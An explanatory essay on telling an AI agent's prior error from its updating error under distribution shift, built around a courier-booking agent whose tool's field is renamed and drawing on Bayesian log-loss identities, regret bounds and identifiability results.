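# Telling prior error from updating error when judging AI agents in new conditions

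## What are prior error and updating error?

An AI agent is software that works on a task over many steps, repeatedly taking an action and reading the result. Most agents today consist of a language model and a harness, the surrounding software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. Developers prepare an agent for the conditions they know about, but the conditions in which people use it keep changing. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. An agent can fail under such a shift through prior error, updating error or both. Prior error means the agent started with a wrong expectation, and updating error means it kept acting on that expectation after the evidence contradicted it.

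Suppose an agent books couriers for an online shop. Every morning it calls the courier company's booking tool and fills in several fields, including one named "postcode". One night the company's engineers rename that field. At eight the next morning the agent sends a booking with the old field name and gets back only the message "request failed". By a quarter past eight it has sent the identical booking ten times, and no parcel has a courier.

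*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) lists renamed parameters and revised descriptions among the ordinary ways tools change after deployment. The first and tenth calls are identical, but they are different mistakes. We can explain the difference with three terms from probability theory.

The prior is what the agent believes before seeing the evidence. "Belief" here is shorthand for the weight that an agent's outputs and actions give to a possibility, and implies nothing about an inner life. The likelihood is how strongly each possibility predicts the evidence. The posterior is what the agent believes after combining the prior with the likelihood. The term "likelihood" is confusing, as Easwaran (2011) complains in *Bayesianism II*, a survey of the philosophy of probability. The "likelihood of a hypothesis" is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis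 holds, not the probability of the hypothesis.

Suppose that at eight o'clock the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the tool changed overnight. The old call is certain to fail if the tool has changed, and otherwise fails one time in twenty because of temporary network trouble. After one failure, the correct posterior for "the tool has changed" is about 17%, so a retry is sensible. After two failures it is about 80%, and after three about 99%, so the agent had no good reason to make calls four to ten. If the error message had named the unknown field, a single failure would have been enough to show that the tool had changed.

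Prior error is loss that comes from what the agent expected before any evidence about the new situation reached it. Updating error is loss that comes from revising beliefs or actions too little, too much or in the wrong direction once evidence is available. Loss means whatever counts as a bad result in the task, such as late parcels or wasted money. For probability forecasts, researchers often use log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual result shrinks. Both kinds of loss belong to the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating this combination. For example, a model that can interpret error messages will still repeat failed actions if the harness cuts the messages off.

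Research on human judgement makes the same distinction. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a model of a person who updates correctly from a different prior, and other models of people whose updating is itself distorted. In one of these, the person stops somewhere between the old belief and the correct new one, which is an example of entrenchment, or moving a belief less than the evidence warrants. The courier agent is an extreme case of entrenchment. The opposite error is overreaction, as when an agent encounters one brief network failure, concludes that the courier company has closed down and cancels the day's orders.

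The point at which retrying becomes an error depends on the evidence, and a count of calls is only a proxy for that. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags an agent as repetitive when it calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. The courier arithmetic also gives a threshold of about three. But an agent can correctly make identical calls, for example when it checks every minute whether a slow job has finished. Because repetition also occurs in successful runs, *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) treats it as a sign that the agent may need help, not as a failure.

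### Avoidable and unavoidable prior error

"Prior error" sounds like an accusation, and often it should not be one. If the courier's tool really does change about one night in a hundred, the agent's 1% was exactly right, and the failed call was the price of a reasonable bet. Any agent that acts before it has evidence will pay that price sometimes. (How large it must be is a question for the theory of regret, which is an agent's total loss minus the loss of a stated comparator on the same sequence.)

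Prior error therefore needs to be split into unavoidable and avoidable parts. The unavoidable part is what a competent developer could not have prevented with the knowledge available at deployment. If the courier company changed its tool without notice, for the first time in years, the lost call looks unavoidable. If the company had announced the change three weeks before the shop deployed the agent, the developer could have prevented the error by reading the announcement.

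This definition is restricted to knowledge available at deployment, which guards against hindsight. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a benchmark in which agents manage a supply chain, applies a similar rule to agents. It compares each agent with a reference policy that receives the same stream of observations. Comparison with a reference that had privileged information would not distinguish an agent that did not know something from one that knew it and failed to act. A developer should likewise be compared with someone who knows what was knowable at deployment and no more.

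The word "prevented" also matters, because an error can be preventable even if nobody could have predicted it. Nobody could have guessed that this field would be renamed on this night, but any competent developer knows that fields get renamed and could have had the agent fetch the current tool description each morning before booking anything. On that view, even the loss from the unannounced change was partly avoidable. How much of it was avoidable depends on how burdensome the check would have been and how common such changes are. That is a judgement about reasonable practice, and people will dispute it. It is relevant to legal fault but doesn't settle it.

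### Three failures outside the pair

The courier story is convenient because the evidence arrives on its own, the agent could in principle understand it, and correcting the belief would directly correct the call. In other cases, any of these conditions can fail.

Suppose the agent can represent only two possibilities, that the tool works or that the tool is down. Each failed call makes it more confident that the tool is down, so it waits longer before trying again. It updates correctly given those possibilities, but it will never conclude that someone renamed the field. This is a missing hypothesis. Ordinary updating cannot reach the true explanation because the agent cannot represent it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are smaller than the world they must reason about, discusses the opposite condition, realizability, in which the prior gives the true environment at least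 some probability. Without realizability, beliefs may even swing back and forth forever.

Sometimes the evidence shows that an agent's prior is missing a hypothesis. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) uses the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people began to breed cobras, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more of them than before. None of the governor's ideas about bounties could account for that result. The paper calls such evidence inexplicable, and in its model this evidence forces an agent to abandon its initial beliefs and adopt others. The courier agent gets no such evidence. "The tool is down" fits the failures well enough that nothing prompts the agent to look for a better explanation. A missing hypothesis is a fault in the prior, but from outside it can look just like stubborn updating.

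In other cases, no evidence reaches the agent. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes calls that remain valid in form while the software behind the tool changes what they do. Suppose the courier's new software accepts the old booking without an error message but sends the parcels to the wrong depot. The agent's tenth booking is as much a prior error as its first, because it still has no evidence to learn from. If the agent is at fault, it is for never checking where the parcels went.

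Halpern and his co-authors also illustrate this with a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe has never skipped a day, so every sunrise fits the theory, and only a missed ritual could show them that it is wrong. They lack what Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, call an epistemic action, a term from cognitive science for an action that improves the evidence for a later choice. It can acquire evidence, as when the courier agent looks up where yesterday's parcels ended up. It can transform evidence, by sorting a week of delivery records by depot so that a pattern shows. Or it can probe, by sending a test parcel to the shop's own address. Longer reasoning cannot replace any of these, because it does not supply observations the agent never made. According to *ACCORD* (2026), which examines how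 agents come to act on incomplete information, agents treat gathering information as optional when they are confident enough in their prior, even if it does not suit the environment, so a strong wrong prior can keep them from getting the evidence that would correct it.

The remaining failure comes after the agent has changed its belief. The agent reads the error, writes in its reasoning that the field now has a different name, and sends the old call anyway. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for when a model has the relevant knowledge but does not act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures its gap by how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, given the agent's own estimated beliefs and preferences. When losses are tallied, this failure counts as updating error because the agent's actions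 did not change when they should have. But the label is misleading as a diagnosis, because the agent correctly revised its belief and a clearer error message would tell it nothing new.

### Three speeds of updating

So far the courier agent has had one morning to learn. Agents also change over longer periods, by other means, and whether a given call counts as a prior error or an updating error depends on the period the evaluator is considering.

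The fastest updating happens within a run. The harness adds the tool's result to the model's context, the text the model works from, and the model's next output depends on it. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's behaviour changes in response to its input, while its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. The change is lost when the run ends unless something saves it.

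Updating across runs needs a place to keep the lesson, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) names two: state that persists in the harness, such as a memory file, and the model's weights. Changing a trained model during use, on the data it meets there and often without correct answers to learn from, goes by the name of test-time adaptation. It is not the usual arrangement. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that cost and complexity lead developers to deploy most language-model agents with frozen weights. A frozen model with no memory outside itself begins every run with the same prior, and can update only within a run or through its developer. (For the same reason a frozen baseline, a copy of an agent that meets the same conditions but may not adapt, is useful for finding out what adaptation contributes.)

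An agent built on a frozen model can still learn from one day to the next if it has an external memory. *Memento-Skills* describes an agent that writes reusable skills into such a memory after each task and retrieves them for later ones. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a commercial version, a scheduled process called "dreaming" that reviews past sessions, picks out recurring mistakes and revises the agents' memory between sessions. Memory can also do harm, because stored records of how to use a tool become invalid when its interface changes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this schema drift. A courier agent with notes that "postcode" has always worked may start the morning with a worse prior than an agent with no notes.

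Developers can also update an agent through patches, retraining and recalls, at very different speeds. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI suggestions, releases new versions of its suggestion model many times a day, using data on which suggestions people accept. By its account, most providers release a new model every few months. Vehicles can take even longer to fix. In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Five months later Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway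 Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). They covered its whole fleet of 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the earliest of these incidents, although roadworks are common. After June, Waymo could no longer say that about closed freeway lanes. A new failure of that kind might still be a prior error for the individual car, but it would be hard to describe as one for the company.

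The courier agent shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose it has a frozen model and no memory. On Monday it fails once, works out the new field name and books everything. On Tuesday it starts afresh and fails once again, as it does every day that week. Each run contains one prior error and a quick recovery, but the repeated failure across the week is an updating error, and whoever left the agent without a memory or a patch is responsible for it. An evaluator who calls something an updating error should therefore specify the timescale.

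### Why the distinction matters

A developer can address prior error by training and testing the agent on a broader range of conditions, including tools that have changed since training. Better memory, monitoring and stopping rules can address updating error. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) notes that agent frameworks already come with loop detectors and caps on the number of steps. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a gentler measure, in which the harness tells the agent after three identical calls to examine the previous result before it retries. These measures are easy to add, but a step cap only limits the damage. The courier agent that stops after three calls has still booked no couriers, and someone has to discover the failure.

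A success rate alone doesn't help in choosing among these remedies. Suppose two agents each handle a hundred bookings, during which the tool changes twenty times. One agent loses the first booking after every change, then recovers immediately. The other anticipates the first nineteen changes and loses no bookings to them, but it doesn't expect the last one and sends the old call for twenty bookings in a row. Both agents score 80%. The first agent's losses are all prior errors, so a stopping rule would prevent none of them. The second agent makes one prior error followed by nineteen updating errors, and a rule that called in a person after the third failure could have prevented most of the updating errors.

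## How much loss must any learner accept in a new situation?

An agent's total loss reflects the difficulty of its situation as well as the quality of its decisions. Ten failed bookings are a poor result on an ordinary morning but may be unavoidable during an outage. Regret, an idea the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, corrects for this by subtracting the loss of a comparator, which is some other way of acting that faces the same sequence of events. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019), a textbook on algorithms that learn while they act, mostly uses the single best choice in hindsight as the comparator, which nobody could have picked without seeing the future.

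Some regret guarantees hold without any assumption about how events arise. In Orabona's opening example, an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1 in each round, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared distance between the two. If the learner always guesses the average of the past numbers, its regret against the best single guess in hindsight never exceeds 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, however the opponent chooses. Over 1,000 rounds, regret is at most 32, or about 0.03 a round. Researchers call an algorithm "no-regret" when its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below, which is misleading because its total regret may keep growing.

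### The cost of a prior

For probability forecasts, an exact formula gives the loss that even a perfect learner must accept. Log loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit if p is 1/2, 2 bits if p is 1/4, and zero if p is 1. Probabilities of successive events multiply, so their log losses add, and a forecaster's total loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

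Now take a Bayesian, meaning a forecaster that starts from a prior and follows the rules of probability exactly. By Bayes' theorem,

posterior of the truth = prior of the truth × (probability of the sequence if the truth holds) ÷ (probability the Bayesian gave to the sequence)

Dividing both sides by the prior and taking logarithms gives

Bayesian's loss − loss of the true hypothesis = log₂(posterior of the truth ÷ prior of the truth)

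The "loss of the true hypothesis" is what a forecaster would have lost if it had known the truth from the start. A posterior cannot exceed 1, so the Bayesian's loss exceeds this by at most log₂(1/prior). If its prior for the truth was 1/8, it loses at most 3 bits more, however long the sequence is.

Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, prove the same bound without assuming that any hypothesis is true. They compare the learner with the best of a set of "experts", which can be any forecasting methods, and the bound holds for every possible sequence of data. Regret against the best expert in hindsight is also never negative, whereas excess loss over the true hypothesis is negative when misleading evidence pushes that hypothesis's posterior below its prior. In that case, the Bayesian has predicted better than the true hypothesis by luck.

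The identity makes it possible to split any forecasting agent's regret into two parts:

agent's loss − truth's loss = (Bayesian's loss − truth's loss) + (agent's loss − Bayesian's loss)

The Bayesian here starts from the agent's own prior, so its extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the truth comes from that prior alone. This extra loss is the agent's prior error. Any further loss by the agent is updating error. The calculation requires the agent's prior, and whether behaviour alone can reveal that prior is a separate problem.

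### Five failed calls

Suppose the courier company's tool normally fails 10% of the time. After a change it fails 90% of the time, with the rest succeeding because a few requests still reach an old server. The agent's prior probability of a change is 1%. The tool has in fact changed, and five calls in a row fail. Each failure is nine times as probable if the tool has changed, so a Bayesian multiplies the odds of a change by 9 each time. The first failure moves the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of 8.3%. A slow agent with the same prior multiplies the odds by 3 after each failure.

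| Failed call | Bayesian's belief in a change afterwards | Bayesian's cost (bits) | Slow agent's belief afterwards | Slow agent's cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 3.06 | 0.029 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.43 | 0.083 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 6.64 | | 11.05 |

The losses are measured relative to a forecaster that knew about the change. That forecaster gives each failure a probability of 90% and loses 0.15 bits a call. Before the first call, both agents put the chance of failure at 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.8%. They lose 3.21 bits when the call fails, which is 3.06 more than the informed forecaster loses. The Bayesian's total excess loss agrees with the identity, since log₂(0.998/0.01) is 6.64. The slow agent's updating error is the 4.41 bits it loses beyond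 the Bayesian's total.

None of the updating error comes from the first call, when neither agent had any evidence. The Bayesian updates perfectly but still loses another 3.58 bits on the next four calls, because its low prior keeps its forecasts low. An evaluator therefore cannot attribute the first failure to the prior and every later one to updating.

An agent can also gain from updating badly, if it is lucky. Suppose an overreacting agent multiplies the odds by 27. Its loss on the five failures is only 4.96 bits, so its updating error on this sequence is −1.68 bits. After one failure, the correct probability of another is 17%, and the overreacting agent's is 27%. Compared with the Bayesian, it would lose 0.70 bits less on a second failure and 0.19 bits more on a success. But by the correct forecast a success is five times as probable, so overreacting increases the agent's loss on average.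 More generally, Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021) prove in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* that any agent's expected error equals that of a Bayesian with the correct prior, plus a shortfall that is never negative. To detect overreaction, an evaluator needs to average over many runs, including runs in which the tool has not changed.

An evaluator who knows what a competent developer would have expected can split the prior error further. Suppose the courier company had announced before deployment that it would rename some fields on one of the next five nights. A sensible prior for the first morning would be 20%, and a Bayesian with that prior loses 2.32 bits over the five failures. The slow agent's 11.05 bits then consist of 2.32 bits of unavoidable prior error, 4.32 of avoidable prior error and 4.41 of updating error.

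The last of these figures assumes a Bayesian who knows exactly how often the tool fails in each condition, but a real agent may not know how much to infer from a failure. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a learner who knows that signals never point systematically the wrong way, but not how reliable they are. It chooses its beliefs to keep its worst-case regret small, measured against an oracle who knows the reliability. With even prior odds and a single signal, its best belief is 3/4, halfway between ignoring the signal and trusting it completely. In large samples, it always moves its beliefs less than the oracle would. It still reaches the truth eventually if the signals carry any information, but its error shrinks roughly as e^(−C√n) after n signals, while the oracle's shrinks exponentially in n. Its worst-case regret never reaches zero, because for any amount of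 data there is some reliability low enough to keep it in doubt.

An agent that multiplies its odds by 3 may have reasonable doubts about its evidence. To call the 4.41 bits an error, an evaluator has to assume the agent should have known the failure rates.

### Why no prior is cheap in every world

A developer who expects a particular change can reduce the agent's loss on discovering it by giving it a higher prior. If the prior for "changed" is 50% instead of 1%, the loss when the agent finds that the tool has changed falls from 6.64 bits to 1 bit, but the loss when it finds that nothing has changed rises from 0.01 bits to 1 bit. If the tool changes one night in a hundred, the average loss is 0.08 bits a night with the 1% prior and 1 bit with the 50% prior. The agent with the 1% prior therefore does much better over a year, even though it does much worse on a night when the tool changes.

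The trade-off is unavoidable because probabilities sum to 1. If a tool could change in 1,000 different ways, a learner must give at least one of them a prior of 1/1,000 or less, and discovering that change means losing at least about 10 bits.

Learners that do not use Bayes' theorem face the same limit. Five calls can succeed or fail in 32 sequences. Any learner that forecasts each call in turn implicitly gives a probability to every sequence, and these probabilities sum to 1, so at least one sequence gets a probability of 1/32 or less. If the world is certain to produce that sequence, the learner loses at least 5 bits, while a forecaster that knew this would lose nothing. Training an agent on a broader range of conditions shifts this loss towards conditions that the developer thinks improbable, but doesn't remove it. The shift is usually worth making.

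### When a wrong prior washes out

A wrong prior matters less as evidence accumulates, and in some settings it is possible to calculate how quickly. Jeon and colleagues analyse an agent that predicts an outcome from d features. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the agent has to learn the weights. The true weights vary around zero, but the agent's prior centres them on some other values, μ. After t observations, where t is at least 4d, the agent's extra expected error on the next prediction is at most

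d‖μ‖² × (2/t² + a term that shrinks roughly exponentially in t)

Here ‖μ‖² measures how far the prior's centre is from the right one. Once the exponential term is negligible, doubling the data cuts the bound to a quarter. The sum of 1/t² over all future rounds is finite, so the wrong centre adds only a limited amount to the agent's total loss, however long it runs.

*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) covers the general case of a learner with the wrong prior and the right likelihoods. The extra loss depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two priors. KL divergence is the average extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when another is correct. If the correct prior for "changed" is 20% and the agent's is 1%, the divergence is 0.62 bits. The wrong prior can add at most this much loss per run, averaged over all runs, including those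 in which the tool has not changed. This limit does not grow with the number of calls, so over T calls the extra loss averages at most 0.62/T bits per call.

With infinitely many hypotheses, it is less certain that the prior's influence will wash out. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) reviews conditions that guarantee a Bayesian will converge on the truth: the truth is among the hypotheses, the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it, and the prior does not spread over too rich a set of possibilities. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that a Bayesian can fail to converge even with a very natural prior.

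### Why a missing hypothesis does not wash out

If the agent assigns the truth a prior of zero, log₂(1/prior) is infinite and the identity sets no upper limit on the loss. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, the agent is certain that one feature has no effect, although it does. The agent's extra error then settles at ½E[ln(1 + x²/σ²)], where x is the value of that feature, σ² is the noise variance and E denotes an average. With a noise variance of 0.01, the extra error is about 2.6 bits per prediction, and more data will not reduce it.

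More data can even make the forecasts worse. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) illustrates this with a learner that can represent only two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time. Suppose the real coin is fair. At first the learner gives the two coins equal weight, so it forecasts a 45% chance of heads, which is nearly right. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds favour the 60% coin by about 800 to 1, and the forecast is almost exactly 60%. The excess loss per toss has risen from 0.007 bits to 0.029. The learner comes to favour the 60% coin because it is closer to the real coin in KL divergence, and the odds grow exponentially because likelihoods multiply.

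When two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner never settles on either. Suppose the courier company runs its old and new software side by side, so that half of all calls fail, and the agent can represent only failure rates of 10% and 90%. Each failure multiplies its odds on the 90% rate by 9 and each success divides them by 9, so its belief keeps shifting between the two rates indefinitely. Most of the time it is confident in one of them, and forecasting with either adds 0.74 bits of loss per call compared with a constant forecast of 50%. The agent's updating error is zero, because a Bayesian with the same two hypotheses would do the same, even though to an observer the agent seems to overreact to every run of successes or failures.

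### Conditions that change partway through

An agent can also fail to consider that conditions might change during the run. Suppose the courier agent considers only whether the tool changed overnight. By noon it has seen 20 more successes than failures, and then an engineer renames the field. Each new failure cancels the evidence from only one earlier success, so after 22 failures in a row, the agent still gives "changed" a probability of 45%. The agent is updating correctly on the assumption that the tool stays the same all day, even though it looks extremely stubborn.

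Static regret, which compares an agent with the best fixed strategy, can completely fail to detect this problem. Suppose the agent makes 100 calls and the engineer renames the field after the 50th. Each name works for half of the calls, so the best fixed choice fails 50 times. An agent that uses the old name for every call also fails 50 times, so its static regret is zero. Measuring adaptation requires a comparator that can also change.

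In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) compare a learner with the best way of cutting the sequence into segments and using one expert in each. With n experts, k changes and ℓ rounds, they show that the learner's extra loss grows at most in proportion to k log n + k log(ℓ/k). The k log n term is the loss from finding the best expert after each change, and the k log(ℓ/k) term is the loss from not knowing when the changes will come. In effect, each change in conditions adds the loss of starting from a new prior.

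Their algorithm, Fixed Share, updates each expert's weight by Bayes' rule, then redistributes a small fraction α of every weight among all the experts. This keeps every expert's weight well above zero, even when one expert has a long record of success. When α is zero, the algorithm reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating and has the weakness that the courier agent showed at noon.

Koolen and de Rooij give an easily computed version of the bound. Suppose there are ten possible field names, and the right one changes three times in 1,000 calls. If α matches the true frequency of changes, Fixed Share loses at most 42.8 bits more than a forecaster that always knew which name to rely on. Identifying the name in each of the four segments accounts for 13.3 of these bits, and the timing of the changes accounts for 29.5. If α is one in ten, as though changes came every tenth call, the bound for the timing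 rises to 161 bits and keeps growing in proportion to the number of calls, because an agent that constantly expects change incurs extra loss during the long periods without any.

An agent can have low regret and still perform badly. If the company adopts an eleventh name, every expert fails, so the comparator fails too, and the agent's regret can stay small even though it books nothing. Regret against a set of experts does not include the loss caused by leaving the right hypothesis out of the set.

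**Dynamic regret** allows the comparator a different action in every round. *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) notes that static regret is the special case in which the comparator never moves. If the comparator can move without limit, no learner can match it. With tosses of a fair coin, for example, the comparator can call every toss correctly, while any learner is wrong half the time on average. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) therefore discusses bounds that depend on how much the comparator or the losses change. A common measure of the comparator's change is path length, P, the sum of the distances between its successive actions.

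For bowl-shaped losses that cannot change too steeply, the best possible dynamic regret grows roughly as √(T(1 + P)). Orabona's account of how to achieve this also shows why good updating is hard. After each round, the learner takes a step in the direction that would have reduced its loss. One part of its regret grows when the steps are too small, because it lags behind changes (entrenchment), and another grows when they are too large, because it reacts to noise (overreaction). The best step size depends on P, which the learner cannot know in advance, so the algorithm runs about log T copies of itself with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well.

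If the path length grows as fast as the number of rounds, so does the bound, which then guarantees nothing useful. When an evaluator limits the comparator to a short path, the regret excludes losses that only a faster-changing strategy could have avoided.

**Regret on every interval.** A good total can include a bad stretch, such as a hundred consecutive failures in 10,000 calls. An earlier measure, adaptive regret, is the worst regret over any stretch of consecutive rounds. But for many problems the best guarantee on it over T rounds is about √T, and *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) notes that this is meaningless for stretches of about √T rounds. It would allow the hundred consecutive failures above. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, ask for a guarantee that depends on the length of the stretch, τ. In standard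 problems their algorithm keeps regret on every stretch to about √τ, multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

It does so by starting new copies of an ordinary learning algorithm at regular intervals, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each copy ignores everything before its start. A supervising algorithm gives more weight to the copies that have recently done well, so soon after a change it can rely on a copy that uses no data from the old conditions. In round t only about log₂ t copies are running. The allowance of √τ permits some loss after each change, while the learner adjusts. The comparator is fixed within each stretch, so the measure is also less strict for stretches that contain a change.

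This guarantee requires the learner to see how every available action would have turned out. Daniely and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve it when the learner sees only the loss from the action it took. Most tool-using agents see only the result of the action they took. When the courier agent's call fails, the agent does not find out whether another field name would have worked.

An evaluator also cannot assume that an agent with low dynamic regret has low regret on every interval, or vice versa. *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* describes the relationship between the two as generally unclear for convex (bowl-shaped) problems.

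### Losses that learning cannot recover

All of these measures test the comparator on the events that the agent met. That is fair to a weather forecaster, whose forecasts do not change the weather, but an agent's actions often change what happens next. Suppose the courier company blocks the shop's account after five failed calls. Calls six to ten would then fail with any field name. The correct name does no better than the old one on the recorded sequence, so standard regret for those calls is zero, even though the company would not have blocked the account if the agent had used the correct name from the start.

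An agent's actions also determine what it can learn. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make even an idealised Bayesian agent misbehave drastically. The log₂(1/prior) ceiling does not prevent this, because it only limits the agent's errors in forecasting events that occur. An agent that wrongly expects a new tool to delete its records will never call the tool. It can keep that belief forever without incurring one bit of loss, while forgoing everything the tool could have done. Exploring would correct the belief, but Leike notes that it can also lead an agent into traps from which it cannot recover. Leike proves that one Bayesian method's regret grows more slowly than time if the environment allows the agent to recover from its mistakes.

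Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the usual algorithms with proven regret bounds try more or less every option, which is safe only if no mistake is permanent. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning an irreparable error, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. Small risks compound when payoffs are multiplied, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore sets a stricter target in this model. Total regret must approach zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas the usual target only requires it to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

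Perfect learning may not make up for a single irreversible error at the start. Suppose the courier agent's first booking sends a refrigerated medicine to the wrong depot, where it spoils. The agent reads the tracking page, corrects its belief at once and books the next 999 parcels correctly. Its updating error is zero, and its prior error in log loss is a few bits. The slow agent from the table would score worse if it wasted five harmless calls before booking everything correctly, but it would do far less damage. To compare the two agents properly, an evaluator has to measure loss by the harm done. Almost all of the first agent's loss is then prior error, which faster updating would not have prevented.

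One way to prevent this loss is to ask someone who already knows. Plaut and colleagues prove that in general an agent must either query a mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, they give an algorithm whose regret and rate of queries both approach zero over a long enough run. The basic rule in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* is to act alone when a situation is close to one the agent has already asked about, and to ask for help otherwise. This works only if new situations look different to the agent from those it has asked about. On the morning after the engineers rename the field, everything the courier agent sees before its first call may look just as it did the day before.

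## Can behaviour alone reveal which error was made?

An evaluator cannot split an agent's loss into prior error and updating error without knowing the agent's prior, which a log of calls does not contain. For example, the slow courier agent starts with a 1% belief in a change and triples the odds after each failure, while a sceptical agent starts at 0.01% but correctly multiplies the odds by 9.

| Failures so far | Slow agent's belief in a change | Sceptical agent's belief in a change |
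|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

After four failures the two agents believe nearly the same thing, so their beliefs at that point cannot show which error each one made. If the tool changes on one night in a hundred, the slow agent had the right prior but updated badly, while the sceptical agent updated correctly from a prior a hundred times too low.

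The agents' actions reveal even less about which error was made. Suppose both agents look up the tool's description once they think a change is more likely than not. Both then make five failing calls before looking it up, so their logs are identical. An agent with the right prior and perfect updating would leave the same log if it waited until it was 99% sure of a change, perhaps because looking things up uses a lot of resources.

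The whole sequence of beliefs does distinguish the two agents, because one agent's odds triple with each failure and the other's grow ninefold. But to judge whether either updates correctly, the evaluator also has to know how likely the agent thinks a failure is with a changed tool and with an unchanged one. Tripling is correct for an agent that thinks a changed tool fails 90% of the time and an unchanged one 30%, since 0.9/0.3 is 3.

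Successful calls would reveal that particular belief, because an agent that held it would divide its odds of a change by 7 after each success, while the slow agent would divide them by 3 if it is equally slow to update in both directions. But a misinformed agent could instead believe that a changed tool fails 75% of the time and an unchanged one 25%. It would then triple its odds after every failure and divide them by 3 after every success. With the same 1% prior, its beliefs about a change would match the slow agent's on every possible sequence of calls, even though it follows Bayes' theorem exactly.

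The misinformed agent's loss is prior error, because it had a false belief about failure rates before the first call. Giving it the true rates would correct that error, but the slow agent may already have them.

### How much a wrong model of the evidence can explain

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, proves how far this problem extends. An analyst studies a large group of identical agents. Each agent reports a belief, receives one piece of evidence and reports its belief again. The analyst sees all of these beliefs without error, but does not know what evidence the agents expected. The analyst then asks whether any set of expectations exists under which all of them followed Bayes' theorem. The answer is yes if and only if there is some constant c such that, for every event A,

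average posterior of A ≤ c × prior of A

With a finite number of possibilities, Bayes' theorem rules out only coming to believe something that the prior gave a probability of zero. If the prior gives every possibility some probability, any pattern of posteriors is consistent with it. Almost any faulty updating rule therefore looks the same as correct updating from wrong expectations about the evidence.

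Molavi's example has two states of the world, H and L, which the agents think equally likely. After the evidence arrives, a quarter of them put the probability of H at 80% and the rest are certain of H. This looks irrational. Everyone moved towards H, and an agent that can predict the direction in which it will change its mind should have changed it already. Yet the agents could have had these expectations:

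| | Evidence that leads to 80% | Evidence that leads to certainty | Evidence that never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| State is H | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| State is L | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Each number is the probability the agents gave in advance to that combination of state and evidence. From the first column, their belief in H is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 80%. They also thought there was a 44% chance of evidence that would have proved L, but such evidence never occurs. The agents update correctly, but from a wrong idea of what evidence they might see.

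A courier agent could get into the same position. Suppose it expects the courier company to send a notice on most mornings when nothing has changed, but the company has never sent such notices. Every morning, before the agent has made a call, the missing notice strengthens its belief that something has changed, which looks from outside like a bias towards alarm.

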